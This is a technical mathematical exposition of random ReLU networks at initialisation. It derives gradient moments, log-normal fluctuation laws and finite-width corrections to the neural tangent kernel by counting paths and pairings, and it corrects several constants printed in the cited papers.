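If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero and gives no single value positive probability, then f(x) and its derivatives at x have the same joint distribution as in a linear network with randomly deleted hidden neurons. Each neuron is deleted with probability 1/2, independently of the weights and the other deletions. Hanin and Nica prove this by randomly flipping the signs of weights.

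For any neuron in the first hidden layer, we can reverse the signs of all its incoming weights with probability 1/2 and, independently, the signs of all its outgoing weights with probability 1/2. This does not change the distribution of the network, because the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero.

With the original weights fixed, the first coin determines whether the neuron is on, because reversing the incoming weights reverses the preactivation. The neuron is therefore on with probability 1/2 whatever the original weights were. Every path through the neuron uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so it picks up a minus sign exactly when the two coins disagree. Whether they disagree is independent of the first coin, so the state and the sign are two independent fair coin flips, and neither depends on the original weights. The sign can be absorbed into the outgoing weights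 without changing their distribution, which leaves the original weights and an independent fair coin for the neuron's state.

The same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. Bahri and colleagues call the result a deep linear network with dropout 1/2, after the training method that deletes random neurons.

### What the replacement covers

At a single input $x$, the replacement holds jointly for the derivatives of the output with respect to all input coordinates. It also holds for $f(x)$, because without biases $f(x)=\sum_p x_p\,\partial f/\partial x_p$. If the biases are nonzero but symmetrically distributed, the sign changes can include them. The derivatives then still match those of the linear network with deletions, but the output has extra terms from paths that start at the biases.

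Some quantities match only up to a random sign, such as the derivative of f with respect to a weight, or the derivative of an output that passes through a final ReLU, as in Hanin and Nica's version of the network. The sign does not affect squares or lengths, so the method also gives the moments of the NTK at one input.

Networks without biases are an exception when a whole layer is off. Every later preactivation is then exactly zero, and reversing signs cannot change it. The output and its derivatives with respect to the input are also zero, so their distributions are still exact. Only derivatives that start above the dead layer can differ. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, handle this by flipping a fresh coin for every neuron whose preactivation is exactly zero. They show that no neuron needs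 a coin flip with probability at least $(1-2^{-n})^L$. The chance of an exception is at most about 1 per cent for 10 layers of width 10, and negligible at width 100.

### The second moment

Let $C_W=2$, so that a weight from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ has variance $2/n_{\ell-1}$. The hidden widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$ may differ. The square of $\partial f/\partial x_p$ is a sum over pairs of paths from p to the output. The coins are independent of the weights, so each term's average is the product of a weight average and a coin average. As in the linear network, the weight average is zero unless the two paths coincide.

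There are $n_1n_2\cdots n_L$ paths. Each contributes the variances of its L+1 weights and a probability of 1/2 for each of its L neurons, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big)^2\Big]=n_1\cdots n_L\cdot\frac{2}{n_0}\cdot\frac{2}{n_1}\cdots\frac{2}{n_L}\cdot\frac1{2^L}=\frac{2}{n_0}.$$

Each hidden layer contributes a factor of 2 from the weight variance and a factor of 1/2 from the coin. These factors cancel, which is how the criticality of $C_W=2$ for ReLU appears in the sum over paths.

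### The fourth moment: each meeting multiplies by six

The fourth power is a sum over four paths from p to the output, and a term has a nonzero average only if every weight in it appears an even number of times. Usually this means that two of the four paths follow one route and two follow another. It is then easier to sum over the two routes, α and β, and count how many sets of four paths correspond to each pair of routes.

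As in the linear network, the three ways to pair four paths give an overall factor of 3, and a collision between α and β triples the number of terms because the four paths can pair up again where they meet. In a ReLU network, a collision also doubles the coin average of each term, because one shared neuron is on with probability 1/2, while two different neurons are both on with probability 1/4. A collision therefore multiplies the contribution by six.

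If α and β collide in two neighbouring layers, all four paths use the same weight between those layers, so there is one arrangement instead of three. The fourth moment of a Gaussian weight is three times its squared variance, which exactly compensates for the missing factor of three.

Now choose the neurons of α and β uniformly at random. They collide in layer ℓ with probability $1/n_\ell$, independently of the other layers. The average factor for that layer is $(1-1/n_\ell)+6/n_\ell=1+5/n_\ell$, and so

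$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big)^4\Big]=3\Big(\frac2{n_0}\Big)^2\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac5{n_\ell}\Big)=\frac{12}{n_0^2}\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac5{n_\ell}\Big).$$

The formula is exact for Gaussian weights. For example, with one input and one hidden neuron, the derivative is $v\,\xi\,u$, where u and v are independent Gaussian weights of variance 2. Its fourth moment is 12 · 12 · ½ = 72, which matches the formula's value of 12 · 6 = 72.

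In the lecture notes of Bahri and colleagues, Boris Hanin's derivation gives the prefactor as $12/n_0^2$ and then as $12/n_0$ within one line. Partway through, it also adds a ReLU at the output, which would halve the answer. The correct prefactor is $12/n_0^2$, as a network with no hidden layers shows. Its derivative is a single Gaussian weight of variance $2/n_0$, with fourth moment $3(2/n_0)^2=12/n_0^2$.

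With Gaussian weights only the length of x matters, so the output obeys the same law, with fourth moment $3K^2\prod(1+5/n_\ell)$ and $K=2|x|^2/n_0$. For one hidden layer this is the $3K^2(1+5/n)$ found earlier from the variance of S. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, compared the formula with simulations at width 100, with about 17 million samples per layer. They scaled the neuron to variance one, which makes its connected fourth moment $3[(1+5/n)^\ell-1]$, or about 0.31 after 2 layers, 0.65 after 4 and 1.43 after 8. A Gaussian density corrected by this one number fitted the simulated distribution better than the plain Gaussian, whose error grew with depth.

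### Why the linear network has 2 where ReLU has 5

In a linear network every neuron is always on, so a collision contributes only the factor 3 from the pairings, and the layer's average is 1 + 2/n. In a ReLU network the colliding paths share the neuron's on/off state, which doubles the factor to 6 and makes the average 1 + 5/n. If each neuron were on with probability p instead of 1/2, the factor would be 3/p. Hanin and Nica treat this general case.

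The same 5 can be derived without paths. Passing through a layer multiplies the shared variance S by $\tfrac2n\chi^2_m$, where m is the number of neurons that are on. On average half the neurons are on, so with m fixed at n/2 this factor has relative variance 4/n, twice the linear network's 2/n. The number m also varies from draw to draw, with relative variance 1/n, which brings the total to 5/n.

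The difference between 2 and 5 has a large effect in deep networks. At width 100, the fourth moment after 10 hidden layers is 1.63 times its Gaussian value for the ReLU network and 1.22 times for the linear network. After 100 layers, these factors are about 131 and 7.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

Let $\mu_4$ be the fourth moment of a weight scaled to variance one, which is 3 for a Gaussian weight and 1.8 for a uniform one. The choice of distribution affects the count only when four paths share a single weight, in which case $\mu_4$ replaces 3. Between two hidden layers, this requires the paths to collide in both layers, which has probability $1/n^2$. The choice of distribution therefore enters at order $1/n^2$ per layer, compared with $5/n$ from the collisions themselves. Summed over $L$ layers, its effect is of order $L/n^2$, which vanishes as the width grows at a fixed ratio of depth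 to width.

The first and last hidden layers are exceptions. All four paths start at the same input coordinate and end at the same output, so paths that meet in either of these layers share a weight even if they meet nowhere else. With two or more hidden layers, each of these two layers contributes about $1+(2\mu_4-1)/n$ instead of $1+5/n$. For ten hidden layers of width 100, the fourth moment is 1.54 times the Gaussian value with uniform weights, slightly below the 1.63 with Gaussian weights.

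The correction at the input end depends on the direction in which the input moves. For a step along a unit vector $u$, it is proportional to $\sum_p u_p^4$. This sum is 1 if the step changes a single coordinate and $1/n_0$ if it spreads evenly over all $n_0$ coordinates.

### The logarithm of the squared gradient

Since S is again a product of one random factor per layer, its logarithm is a sum of L nearly independent small terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum should be close to Gaussian.

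Hanin and Nica prove this for a fixed unit vector u. Let J be the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer after its ReLU, that is, the table of derivatives of that layer's activations with respect to the input coordinates. Then Ju is the rate at which the layer changes as the input moves along u. Its average squared length is $n_L/n_0$. Their theorem states that

$$\ln\Big(\frac{n_0}{n_L}|Ju|^2\Big)\approx\mathcal N\Big(-\frac\beta2,\;\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=5\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{n_\ell}+\frac{2(\mu_4-3)}{n_1}\sum_p u_p^4,$$

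where $\mathcal N(a,b)$ is a Gaussian with mean a and variance b. The squared length is therefore approximately log-normal. For a linear network the 5 becomes 2 and the factor 2 in the last term becomes 1.

The theorem has two error bounds. The first is for the moments. If k(k−1)/2 is smaller than every width, the k-th moment of the scaled squared length is $\exp\big[\tfrac{k(k-1)}2\beta\big]$, up to an error of order $\sum1/n_\ell^2$ in the exponent. The proof counts sets of k paths, any two of which can meet. The second bound is for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities of two distributions. For β in a fixed range away from zero, this distance is at most of order $\big(\sum1/n_\ell^2\big)^{1/5}$. Hanin and Nica prove this bound separately, using a central limit theorem for martingales, because other distributions have the same moments as a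 log-normal.

The distance bound is weak at practical widths. If depth grows in proportion to width, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it requires a network 32 times as wide. Hanin and Nica's corollary for ReLU gradients omits the power 1/5, but the theorem it is meant to follow from supports only the weaker bound, with that power. The approximation is probably much better than either proof guarantees, at least for low moments. The table compares the exact second moment of the scaled squared length with its log-normal value for Gaussian weights and width 100. The last two columns follow from the log-normal law.

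| Hidden layers | β | Exact second moment | Log-normal second moment | Median squared length | Draws above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 0.78 | 36% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 4.32 | 4.48 | 0.47 | 27% |
| 100 | 5 | 131 | 148 | 0.08 | 13% |

The choice $C_W=2$ fixes the mean at 1 in every row. At 100 layers, however, the typical draw has a squared length of about a twelfth of the mean, and a minority of very large draws raises the mean to 1. A network can therefore satisfy the criticality condition exactly and still start with vanishing gradients in most draws and exploding gradients in a few.

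The law needs a small change for a single derivative $\partial f/\partial x_p$ of a network with one output. With Gaussian weights, the square of this derivative contains a log-normal factor, which describes the variance that all outputs share, and the independent squared Gaussian $g^2$ from the linear network's product formula, which stays random at every width. Bahri and colleagues state that the square is log-normal, which leaves out $g^2$.

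Dirksen and colleagues use the coin flips to prove a bound that holds with high probability. They first fix the coins, which leaves a product of Gaussian matrices whose sizes are the numbers of neurons that are on. With their scaling of the weights, the gradient of the output at one fixed input has a length between two constant multiples of $\sqrt{n_0}$. The proof requires a width of at least order $L^2\ln L$ because it keeps the number of on neurons in every layer equal to $n/2$ up to a relative error of about $1/(4L)$. The log-normal law suggests that a width proportional to $L$ is enough for a typical draw, since upward and downward fluctuations in different layers partly cancel.

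### One narrow layer is enough to spread the gradients

Apart from the small correction for non-Gaussian weights, β depends on the architecture only through the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths. Ten hidden layers of width 100 have a sum of 0.1 and β = 0.5. If one of them shrinks to width 5, the sum rises to 0.29 and β to 1.45. That one layer spreads the gradients as much as 20 layers of width 100 would. Widening the other nine layers to 1,000 lowers β only to 1.045, because the narrow layer alone contributes 1. For a given depth and total number of hidden neurons, equal widths make the sum as small as possible.

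In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin (2018) showed that the variance among the squared entries of a single network's Jacobian grows exponentially with the same sum of reciprocal widths. He also trained networks of many shapes, with 100 independent runs each, and plotted the average number of passes through the data needed to reach 20 per cent accuracy against this sum. He suggests that when the sum is too large, early training is very slow and a network may take many passes to do better than chance.

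Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, identify two ways in which a deep ReLU network can fail at the start of training. The mean squared length of the activations can grow or shrink exponentially, which setting $C_W=2$ prevents. The variance of that squared length can also become exponentially large. Fully connected networks avoid this if the sum of reciprocal widths stays constant as depth increases, so deeper networks must also be wider. Residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input, do not have the variance problem once the mean is under control. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, proved for a large class of activation functions, not only ReLU, that a simplified form of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs if and only if $L/n$ is large.

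### An earlier path model

Path sums for ReLU gradients predate the coin-flip proof. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) wrote the gradient as a sum over active paths and observed that the weights of different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance of the gradients at two inputs is therefore the number of paths active at both, times the variance of one path's weight.

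Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that half the neurons in each layer are on for any input and that a quarter are on for both of any two inputs. With N neurons per layer, weight variance 2/N and L layers, there are $(N/2)^L$ active paths, each with variance $(2/N)^L$, so the gradient has variance 1 at every depth. Only $(N/4)^L$ paths are active at both inputs, so the covariance is $2^{-L}$. The correlation between gradients at different inputs would therefore halve with each layer, an effect they called shattering. In their experiments, the gradient of a 24-layer network with a scalar input and 200 neurons per layer looked like white noise as the input varied. They suggested that residual networks are easier to train partly because their gradients lose correlation much more slowly.

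The model treats the on/off pattern as given and averages only over the weights. For a single input, Hanin and Nica's proof later justified that step, including the assumption that half the neurons are on. For two inputs, the model assumes that a quarter of the neurons are on for both, which does not hold in general. Balduzzi and colleagues measured this share on 100 networks with 100 neurons per layer. It was a quarter with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values over a batch of inputs to mean zero and variance one, but rose with depth without it.

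### Where two inputs break the argument

The infinite-width kernel recursion explains this rise. If the preactivations at two inputs have correlation cos φ, a neuron is active at both with probability $\tfrac12(1-\varphi/\pi)$. For perpendicular inputs, this probability is 0.25 in the first layer, about 0.30 in the second and 0.33 in the third. Each layer multiplies the correlation between the gradients by 1 − φ/π, which starts at 1/2 and rises towards 1. After 10 hidden layers the correlation is about 0.034, about 34 times the $2^{-10}$ of the earlier model. In a wide ReLU network without biases or normalisation, gradients at different inputs therefore lose their correlation much more slowly than the model predicts.

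At finite width, the sign-changing proof does not extend to two inputs, because reversing the weights into a neuron reverses its state at both inputs at once. A neuron that was on for both becomes off for both, and one that was on only for the first becomes on only for the second. The random signs therefore make each state a fair coin flip, but they cannot change whether the two states agree. Agreement depends on the direction of the incoming weights relative to the two inputs. Every neuron has the same state at x and 2x, while every neuron in the first layer has opposite states at x and −x. For two inputs of unit length, Dirksen and colleagues show that the share of neurons in a wide first layer whose states disagree is roughly proportional to the distance between the inputs.

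An average over two inputs therefore does not split into a weight average and a coin average, and the count of collisions no longer applies. In deeper layers the angle between the two signals also varies from draw to draw, so the states depend on all the weights below. Results at one input can still give bounds at others. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues show that the steepest slope over all inputs exceeds the slope at one fixed input only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. The joint distribution at several inputs is harder to analyse, and much less is known about it when depth and width grow together, according to *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026).

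## The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network at one input

At infinite width, the neural tangent kernel at a single input, Θ(x,x), is the same for every draw of the weights and stays fixed during training. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) uses path sums to show that both properties fail in ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

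### The kernel as a sum over pairs of paths

As before, the network has no active biases and $C_W=2$. We take derivatives with respect to the rescaled weights $\hat W$, which have variance one. For a path γ, let $x_\gamma$ be the input coordinate where it starts, and let wt(γ) be the product of the weights W along it, or zero if any neuron on it is off. The output is the sum of $x_\gamma\,\mathrm{wt}(\gamma)$ over all paths.

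A tiny change in one weight does not switch any neuron on or off, except in cases that have probability zero or contribute nothing. So wt(γ) is simply proportional to each weight on the path, and differentiating it with respect to the weight on an edge e means dividing by that weight:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat W_e}=\sum_{\gamma\ni e}x_\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{wt}(\gamma)}{\hat W_e}.$$

The sum runs over the paths that use the edge e. Squaring it gives a sum over pairs of paths, and adding up all the edges gives the kernel:

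$$\Theta(x,x)=\sum_{\gamma_1,\gamma_2}x_{\gamma_1}x_{\gamma_2}\sum_{e\in\gamma_1\cap\gamma_2}\frac{\mathrm{wt}(\gamma_1)\,\mathrm{wt}(\gamma_2)}{\hat W_e^2}.$$

A pair of paths contributes once for every edge they share. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the only path that is on at x = 1 has the weights 0.8 and $v_1$. It pairs with itself, so both of its edges contribute. The incoming edge contributes $2v_1^2$, where the 2 comes from the rescaling, and the outgoing edge contributes 0.64.

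### Why the mean has no correction

As with the mean square of the output, only pairs of identical paths survive the averaging. A path paired with itself shares all L+1 of its edges. Dividing by $\hat W_e^2$ does not alter the average of a term, because $\hat W_e^2$ has mean one. Each path therefore contributes L+1 times what it contributes to $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]=(L+1)\,K,\qquad K=\frac{2|x|^2}{n_0}.$$

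The number of paths cancels the widths exactly as it did for the second moment of the gradient. This is also the value that the infinite-width recursion gives, so the mean is right at any width, and for any symmetric weight distribution with variance one and a density. (The same holds for other scale-invariant activation functions, which come up again with the Feynman rules for the kernel.)

Hanin and Nica also train the biases, starting them at zero. The derivative with respect to a bias is a sum over paths that begin at its neuron. Each layer's biases add 1 to the mean, apart from a negligible correction for draws in which a whole layer is off, so the total becomes (L+1)(K+1). They give the output weights variance 1/n instead of 2/n, and print half this total, $(L+1)\big(\tfrac12+|x|^2/n_0\big)$. Under their scaling the output bias should contribute 1, not ½, so the printed value is too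 small by ½. The error doesn't affect how the kernel scales.

### Four paths and two marked edges

The square of the kernel is a sum over four paths with two marked edges. Paths 1 and 2 share the first marked edge, and paths 3 and 4 share the second. Without the marks, the sum would be the fourth-moment sum of the previous section, in which collisions multiply the total by 1 + 5/n for each hidden layer.

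Each of the two marks can sit in any of the L+1 weight matrices, which multiplies the sum by $(L+1)^2$. The squared mean contains the same factor, so it cancels when the second moment is divided by the squared mean. The marks also restrict the pairing. Where paths 1 and 2 share a marked edge, paths 3 and 4 must run together. A collision in the layers between the marks can change the pairs, but the paths must be back in their original pairs by the second mark. Hanin and Nica show that this restriction changes the sum by at most a constant factor, whatever the depth. The kernel's second moment, relative to its squared mean, is therefore still exponential in the depth-to-width ratio.

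### The theorem and its exponent

The theorem covers a fully connected ReLU network with one linear output, at one fixed input. The weights are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, has a density, and has variance one and a finite fourth moment before rescaling. The biases start at zero. With

$$\beta=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{n_\ell},$$

which is L/n for equal widths, Hanin and Nica prove for equal widths that

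$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\simeq\exp(5\beta)\,\big(1+O(\beta/n)\big).$$

The sign ≃ means that the left side lies between two constant multiples of the right side. The constants do not depend on depth or width, but the theorem does not give their values. (The sum printed in the paper also runs over the output layer, whose width is 1. That multiplies the estimate by a fixed number, which the constants absorb.)

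This β is one fifth of the β in the log-normal law for gradients. Bahri and colleagues mix the two conventions. They define β as five times the sum but still print exp(5β) for the kernel, which would make the exponent 25L/n instead of the correct 5L/n.

For general widths, the theorem has separate terms for weights and biases. The bias terms grow more slowly because their paths start partway up the network and have fewer layers in which to collide. For an input with coordinates of ordinary size, the weight terms determine the growth.

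### Putting numbers on the spread

The factor exp(5β) is 1.025 for a network with 5 hidden layers of width 1,000 and 148 for one with 100 hidden layers of width 100. Because the constants are unknown, we cannot calculate standard deviations from these values using the theorem alone, or even conclude that the first network's kernel has a small spread.

If the weights are Gaussian and only the weights are trained, counting pairings fills the gap. Consider one hidden layer and the pairings of the four paths just below and just above it. If the pairing stays the same, the two routes use different neurons with probability 1 − 1/n, which gives a factor of 1, or the same neuron with probability 1/n, which gives a factor of 2 because of the shared on/off state. The sum is 1 + 1/n. Changing to either of the other two pairings requires a collision and contributes 2/n. Over k hidden layers, the total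 weight of all sequences that start and end in the same pairing is

$$\tfrac13\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^k+\tfrac23\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^k .$$

This applies to the k layers between the two marks. The other L − k layers contribute 1 + 5/n each, because nothing restricts the pairing there. Averaging over the positions i and j of the marks gives the exact ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2}=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L}\Big[\frac13+\frac23A\Big],\qquad A=\frac1{(L+1)^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{L+1}\Big(\frac{n-1}{n+5}\Big)^{|i-j|}.$$

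The bracket always lies between ⅓ and 1, so these are the theorem's constants in this case, with $(1+5/n)^L$ replacing exp(5β). With one hidden layer, the ratio is 1 + 3/n.

| Hidden layers | Width | exp(5L/n) | Exact ratio | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.025 | 1.017 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 100 | 148 | 68 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 148 | 76 | 8.7 |

The first and last rows have the same width, but in the last row the kernel's standard deviation is almost nine times its mean. The network in the last row is ten times wider than the one in the middle row, but this does not reduce the ratio because the depth grew with the width.

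Hanin and Nica's statement that the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean whenever the ratio L/n stays away from zero is too strong for small ratios. At width 100, the standard deviation first exceeds the mean at 19 hidden layers. The spread is still large in networks of ordinary depth and width. With 30 hidden layers of width 200, about the deepest network in the simulations of Guillen and colleagues, the mean kernel agrees with the infinite-width value, but the standard deviation across draws is nearly 90 per cent of the mean.

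### The first training step

The second theorem concerns how much the kernel moves. Suppose the network takes one gradient step with learning rate η on the squared error $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$ at the same input x. To first order in η, the kernel changes by

$$\Delta\Theta=-2\eta\sum_{e_1,e_2}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\hat W_{e_1}}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\hat W_{e_1}\partial\hat W_{e_2}}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\hat W_{e_2}}\,\big(f(x)-y\big).$$

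(If biases are trained as well, mixed terms appear, but none with two biases, because the output is piecewise linear in them.) The part with the target y averages to zero, as before. The rest is again a sum over four paths and two marked edges, but arranged differently. Path 2 now comes from the second derivative and must use both marked edges. It shares the first with path 1 and the second with path 3, while path 4 has no mark.

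At the first mark, then, path 2 is paired with path 1, and at the second it is paired with path 3. It can change partners only at a collision. This is why the mean change vanishes as the width grows at fixed depth, whereas the second moment of Θ does not. If the marks are k layers apart, the chance of a collision between them is about k/n. Adding this up over all positions of the marks gives something of order $L^3/n$, compared with L for the mean kernel. For equal widths Hanin and Nica obtain

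$$\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Theta(x,x)]\big|}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]}\simeq\eta\,\frac{L\beta}{n_0}\,\exp(5\beta).$$

Their statement of the theorem omits the sign, but the derivation shows that the average change is negative. On average over draws, the target has no effect and the step pulls the output towards zero, shrinking the weights on the active paths.

The factor $L\beta=L^2/n$ comes from the collision that the marks require. The factor $1/n_0$ comes from $|x|^2/n_0$ in the theorem for general widths, with an input of length 1. If each coordinate has size about 1, then $|x|^2/n_0$ is about 1 and the input dimension disappears from the formula. Therefore, Hanin and Nica's remark that the mean change goes to zero if $L^2/(n\,n_0)$ does applies to inputs of fixed length.

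The pairing count also supplies the constant here. For Gaussian weights and small L/n, with only the weights trained, the mean relative change is

$$-\frac43\,\eta K\,\frac{L(L+2)}{n}.$$

The learning rate must shrink as depth grows, though, because gradient descent on one example in a very wide network converges steadily only if η is below 2/Θ, and Θ grows like L. A learning rate of $1/\mathbb{E}[\Theta]$ turns $L^2/n$ into $L/n$, which agrees with the scaling in the lecture notes of Bahri and colleagues. In the 5-layer network of width 1,000, the first step then lowers the mean kernel by 0.8 per cent. For 100 layers of width 100, the first-order formula gives a drop of 63 times the mean, which is impossible because Θ is never negative. A few draws with very large kernels dominate that average, and the step is far too long for the first-order formula to hold for them.

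### What the fixed-kernel picture needs

Predicting training from a fixed kernel requires a kernel that is nearly the same for every random initialisation and barely changes during training. At $C_W=2$, both conditions amount to $L/n$ being small. The theorems cover only one input and the first training step, so they can rule out a fixed-kernel description for deep, narrow networks but do not establish it for others. Later sections cover how the kernel changes over a whole training run. Hanin and Nica conjecture that there is a useful intermediate regime, with depth and width both large and $L/n$ small but nonzero, where a network is stable enough to train and its kernel still adapts to the data.

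Simulations support the dependence on L/n. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, sampled 500 initialisations for each of many ReLU networks of width 100, 200 and 500. At $C_W=2$ and above, the spread of Θ(x,x) grew with L/n, and the spread was only slightly larger for kernel values at two different inputs. With $C_W$ below 2, the spread stayed low at any depth. They also prove that with $C_W$ below 2, the mean relative change in the kernel at the first training step goes to zero when depth and width grow together.

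With a smaller $C_W$, however, the signal and the gradients fade with depth, the biases come to dominate the kernel, and its values at different inputs become nearly equal, so it barely distinguishes between inputs. In Seleznova and Kutyniok's training runs on images of handwritten digits, the kernel changed noticeably even in this regime.

Seleznova and Kutyniok's formula for the spread at large depth conflicts with Hanin and Nica's theorem. The formula has an extra factor that falls like n/(2L), so it eventually drops below any constant multiple of exp(5β). The pairing count agrees with the theorem. Seleznova and Kutyniok allow correlation between the forward and backward signals only within a single layer, which leaves out the cases where the paths swap partners at one collision and swap back at a later one. These cases contribute only about $8/n^2$ for each pair of layers, but there are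 about $L^2/2$ pairs.

Terjék (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, proved that the kernel of a critical network concentrates around its infinite-width value if layer k has width $k^2m$, with m large. The result covers activation functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, including ReLU and the absolute value, and its bound is better for the absolute value than for ReLU. With these widths, the sum of reciprocals never exceeds about 1.64/m, so β stays small at any depth. Terjék concludes that widths have to grow quadratically for the limit to be accurate. But at one input, Hanin and Nica's exponent implies that equal widths also work if they are much larger than the total number of layers.

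## How fast correlation functions with derivatives shrink with width

The tangent kernel of a wide ReLU network changes very little in the first training step because paths must share a neuron before they can be paired differently. Counting these shared neurons takes work and has to be redone for every new average. Dyer and Gur-Ari proposed a rule that gives the power of the width directly, for the average of any product of outputs and their derivatives with respect to the weights. They stated it as a conjecture, and they and others have since proved it for several kinds of network.

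### The rule

The rule applies to averages of m factors, each of which is the output f at some input or one of its derivatives with respect to the rescaled weights. Every parameter index occurs exactly twice and is summed over all parameters. The network has no biases, and its depth and inputs stay fixed as n grows.

Draw a point for each factor, and a line between two points if their factors share an index. The points fall into connected groups, called clusters. Let $n_e$ be the number of clusters with an even number of points and $n_o$ the number with an odd number. The conjecture is that the average is at most a constant times $n^{s}$, where

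$$s=n_e+\frac{n_o}{2}-\frac m2 .$$

(If m is odd, the average is zero, by the same reversal of signs in the last layer that makes the average output zero.)

The product of four outputs, $\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)f(x_3)f(x_4)]$, contains no derivatives, so each output is its own cluster. With $n_o=4$ and $m=4$, the exponent is 0. This is correct because the Gaussian terms of Wick's formula survive at infinite width. The rule bounds the whole average, and the connected part is smaller, of order $1/n$.

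The average of the kernel, $\sum_\mu\mathbb{E}[g_\mu(x_1)g_\mu(x_2)]$, has two points and one line. One even cluster and $m=2$ again give an exponent of 0.

The mean rate of change of the kernel contains the average

$$\sum_{\mu,\nu}\mathbb{E}\big[g_\mu(x_1)\,g_\nu(x_2)\,h_{\mu\nu}(x_3)\,f(x_4)\big].$$

The second derivative h shares the index μ with one gradient and ν with the other, so these three factors form a cluster, and $f(x_4)$ forms a cluster by itself. With $n_o=2$ and $m=4$, the exponent is $1-2=-1$. The kernel of a wide network therefore initially changes at a rate of order $1/n$.

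### Derivatives as forced edges

Wick's theorem sums over all pairings of the weights. A pair of summed derivatives selects some of these pairings. Let V be the output weights, rescaled to variance one. The derivative of $V_i$ with respect to $V_k$ is $\delta_{ik}$, and

$$\sum_k\delta_{ik}\,\delta_{jk}=\delta_{ij},$$

which is also the covariance of $V_i$ and $V_j$.

Differentiating two factors with respect to the same weight and summing over that weight removes one V from each factor and leaves $\delta_{ij}$, just as pairing the two V's would. The average with derivatives is therefore a sum over only those diagrams of the average without derivatives that have an edge between the vertices representing the two factors. Dyer and Gur-Ari knew of no earlier use in physics of diagrams with such derivatives.

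The proof is short for one linear hidden layer. The output is $f(x)=n^{-1/2}\sum_iV_i\,(U_i\cdot x)$, where U holds the rescaled first-layer weights. As in the count for the fourth moment, a diagram consists of closed loops in which V edges and U edges alternate, so each loop has an even number of vertices. A diagram with l loops is of order $n^{l-m/2}$.

Forced edges keep each cluster inside a single loop. An even cluster can have a loop to itself, but an odd cluster must share its loop with at least one other odd cluster. There are therefore at most $n_e+n_o/2$ loops, and the rule follows.

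For deeper linear networks, a diagram with c connected pieces is at most of order $n^{c-m/2}$, by the earlier surface argument. Each piece has an even number of vertices, so counting clusters as before completes the proof.

The kernel's rate of change can be computed exactly for one linear hidden layer with a single input x = 1. The only nonzero second derivatives are with respect to $V_i$ and $U_i$ of the same neuron, and each equals $n^{-1/2}$. Multiplying by the gradients $n^{-1/2}U_i$ and $n^{-1/2}V_i$ and summing over neurons gives $f/n$, which doubles because the derivatives can be taken in either order. Multiplying by $f$ and averaging then gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]/n=2/n$. In diagrams, the vertex for the second derivative h has one forced edge to each gradient, and all four vertices lie on one loop, which gives $n^{1-2}=n^{-1}$. The factor of 2 counts the choices of which forced edge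 is a V edge.

### Which networks the proofs cover

Dyer and Gur-Ari also proved the rule for ReLU networks of any depth if all inputs are equal. At a single input, independent fair coins can replace the on/off states of the neurons. Wick's theorem then applies to the weights as in a linear network, and each term gains a coin average of at most 1 in size, which cannot raise the power of n. They write out the proof only for products without derivatives. With derivatives, the random signs still cancel, because every weight that occurs in one derivative occurs in another and, with probability 1, a small enough change in a weight does not change the on/off states. The coin argument fails at two different inputs, so the proof does not cover that case.

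A network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function needs a different argument, because the weights U are now inside σ. Every factor still contains a single sum over neurons and, before differentiation, one V outside σ. Pairing two V's or summing a pair of derivatives makes two neuron indices equal. The number of free indices is then the number of connected groups, and counting V's shows that each group contains an even number of odd clusters. The remaining averages of σ and its derivatives do not depend on n.

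The same argument does not work in a deep network, where even the weights next to the last layer lie inside an activation function. Aitken and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations*, handle any depth by multiplying out the polynomial activations. Each output becomes a finite sum of tree-shaped terms, with one output weight at the root and several weights from each lower matrix. These terms are polynomials in Gaussian weights, so Wick's theorem applies.

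Their proof builds a pairing one pair of weights at a time, starting at the output:

- A pair of output weights adds two factors and one connected piece, so the exponent, which is the number of pieces minus m/2, stays the same.
- A pair of weights from a lower matrix adds no factors. If both weights belong to the same piece, the new sums over neurons and the factors from the weight scaling cancel.
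- If the pair joins two separate pieces, it also makes two previously independent neuron indices equal, which costs a factor of n.

Derivatives again force pairings. A weight can now occur several times in a term, so differentiation also produces numerical factors, such as the 2 in the derivative of $U^2$. These factors do not depend on the width.

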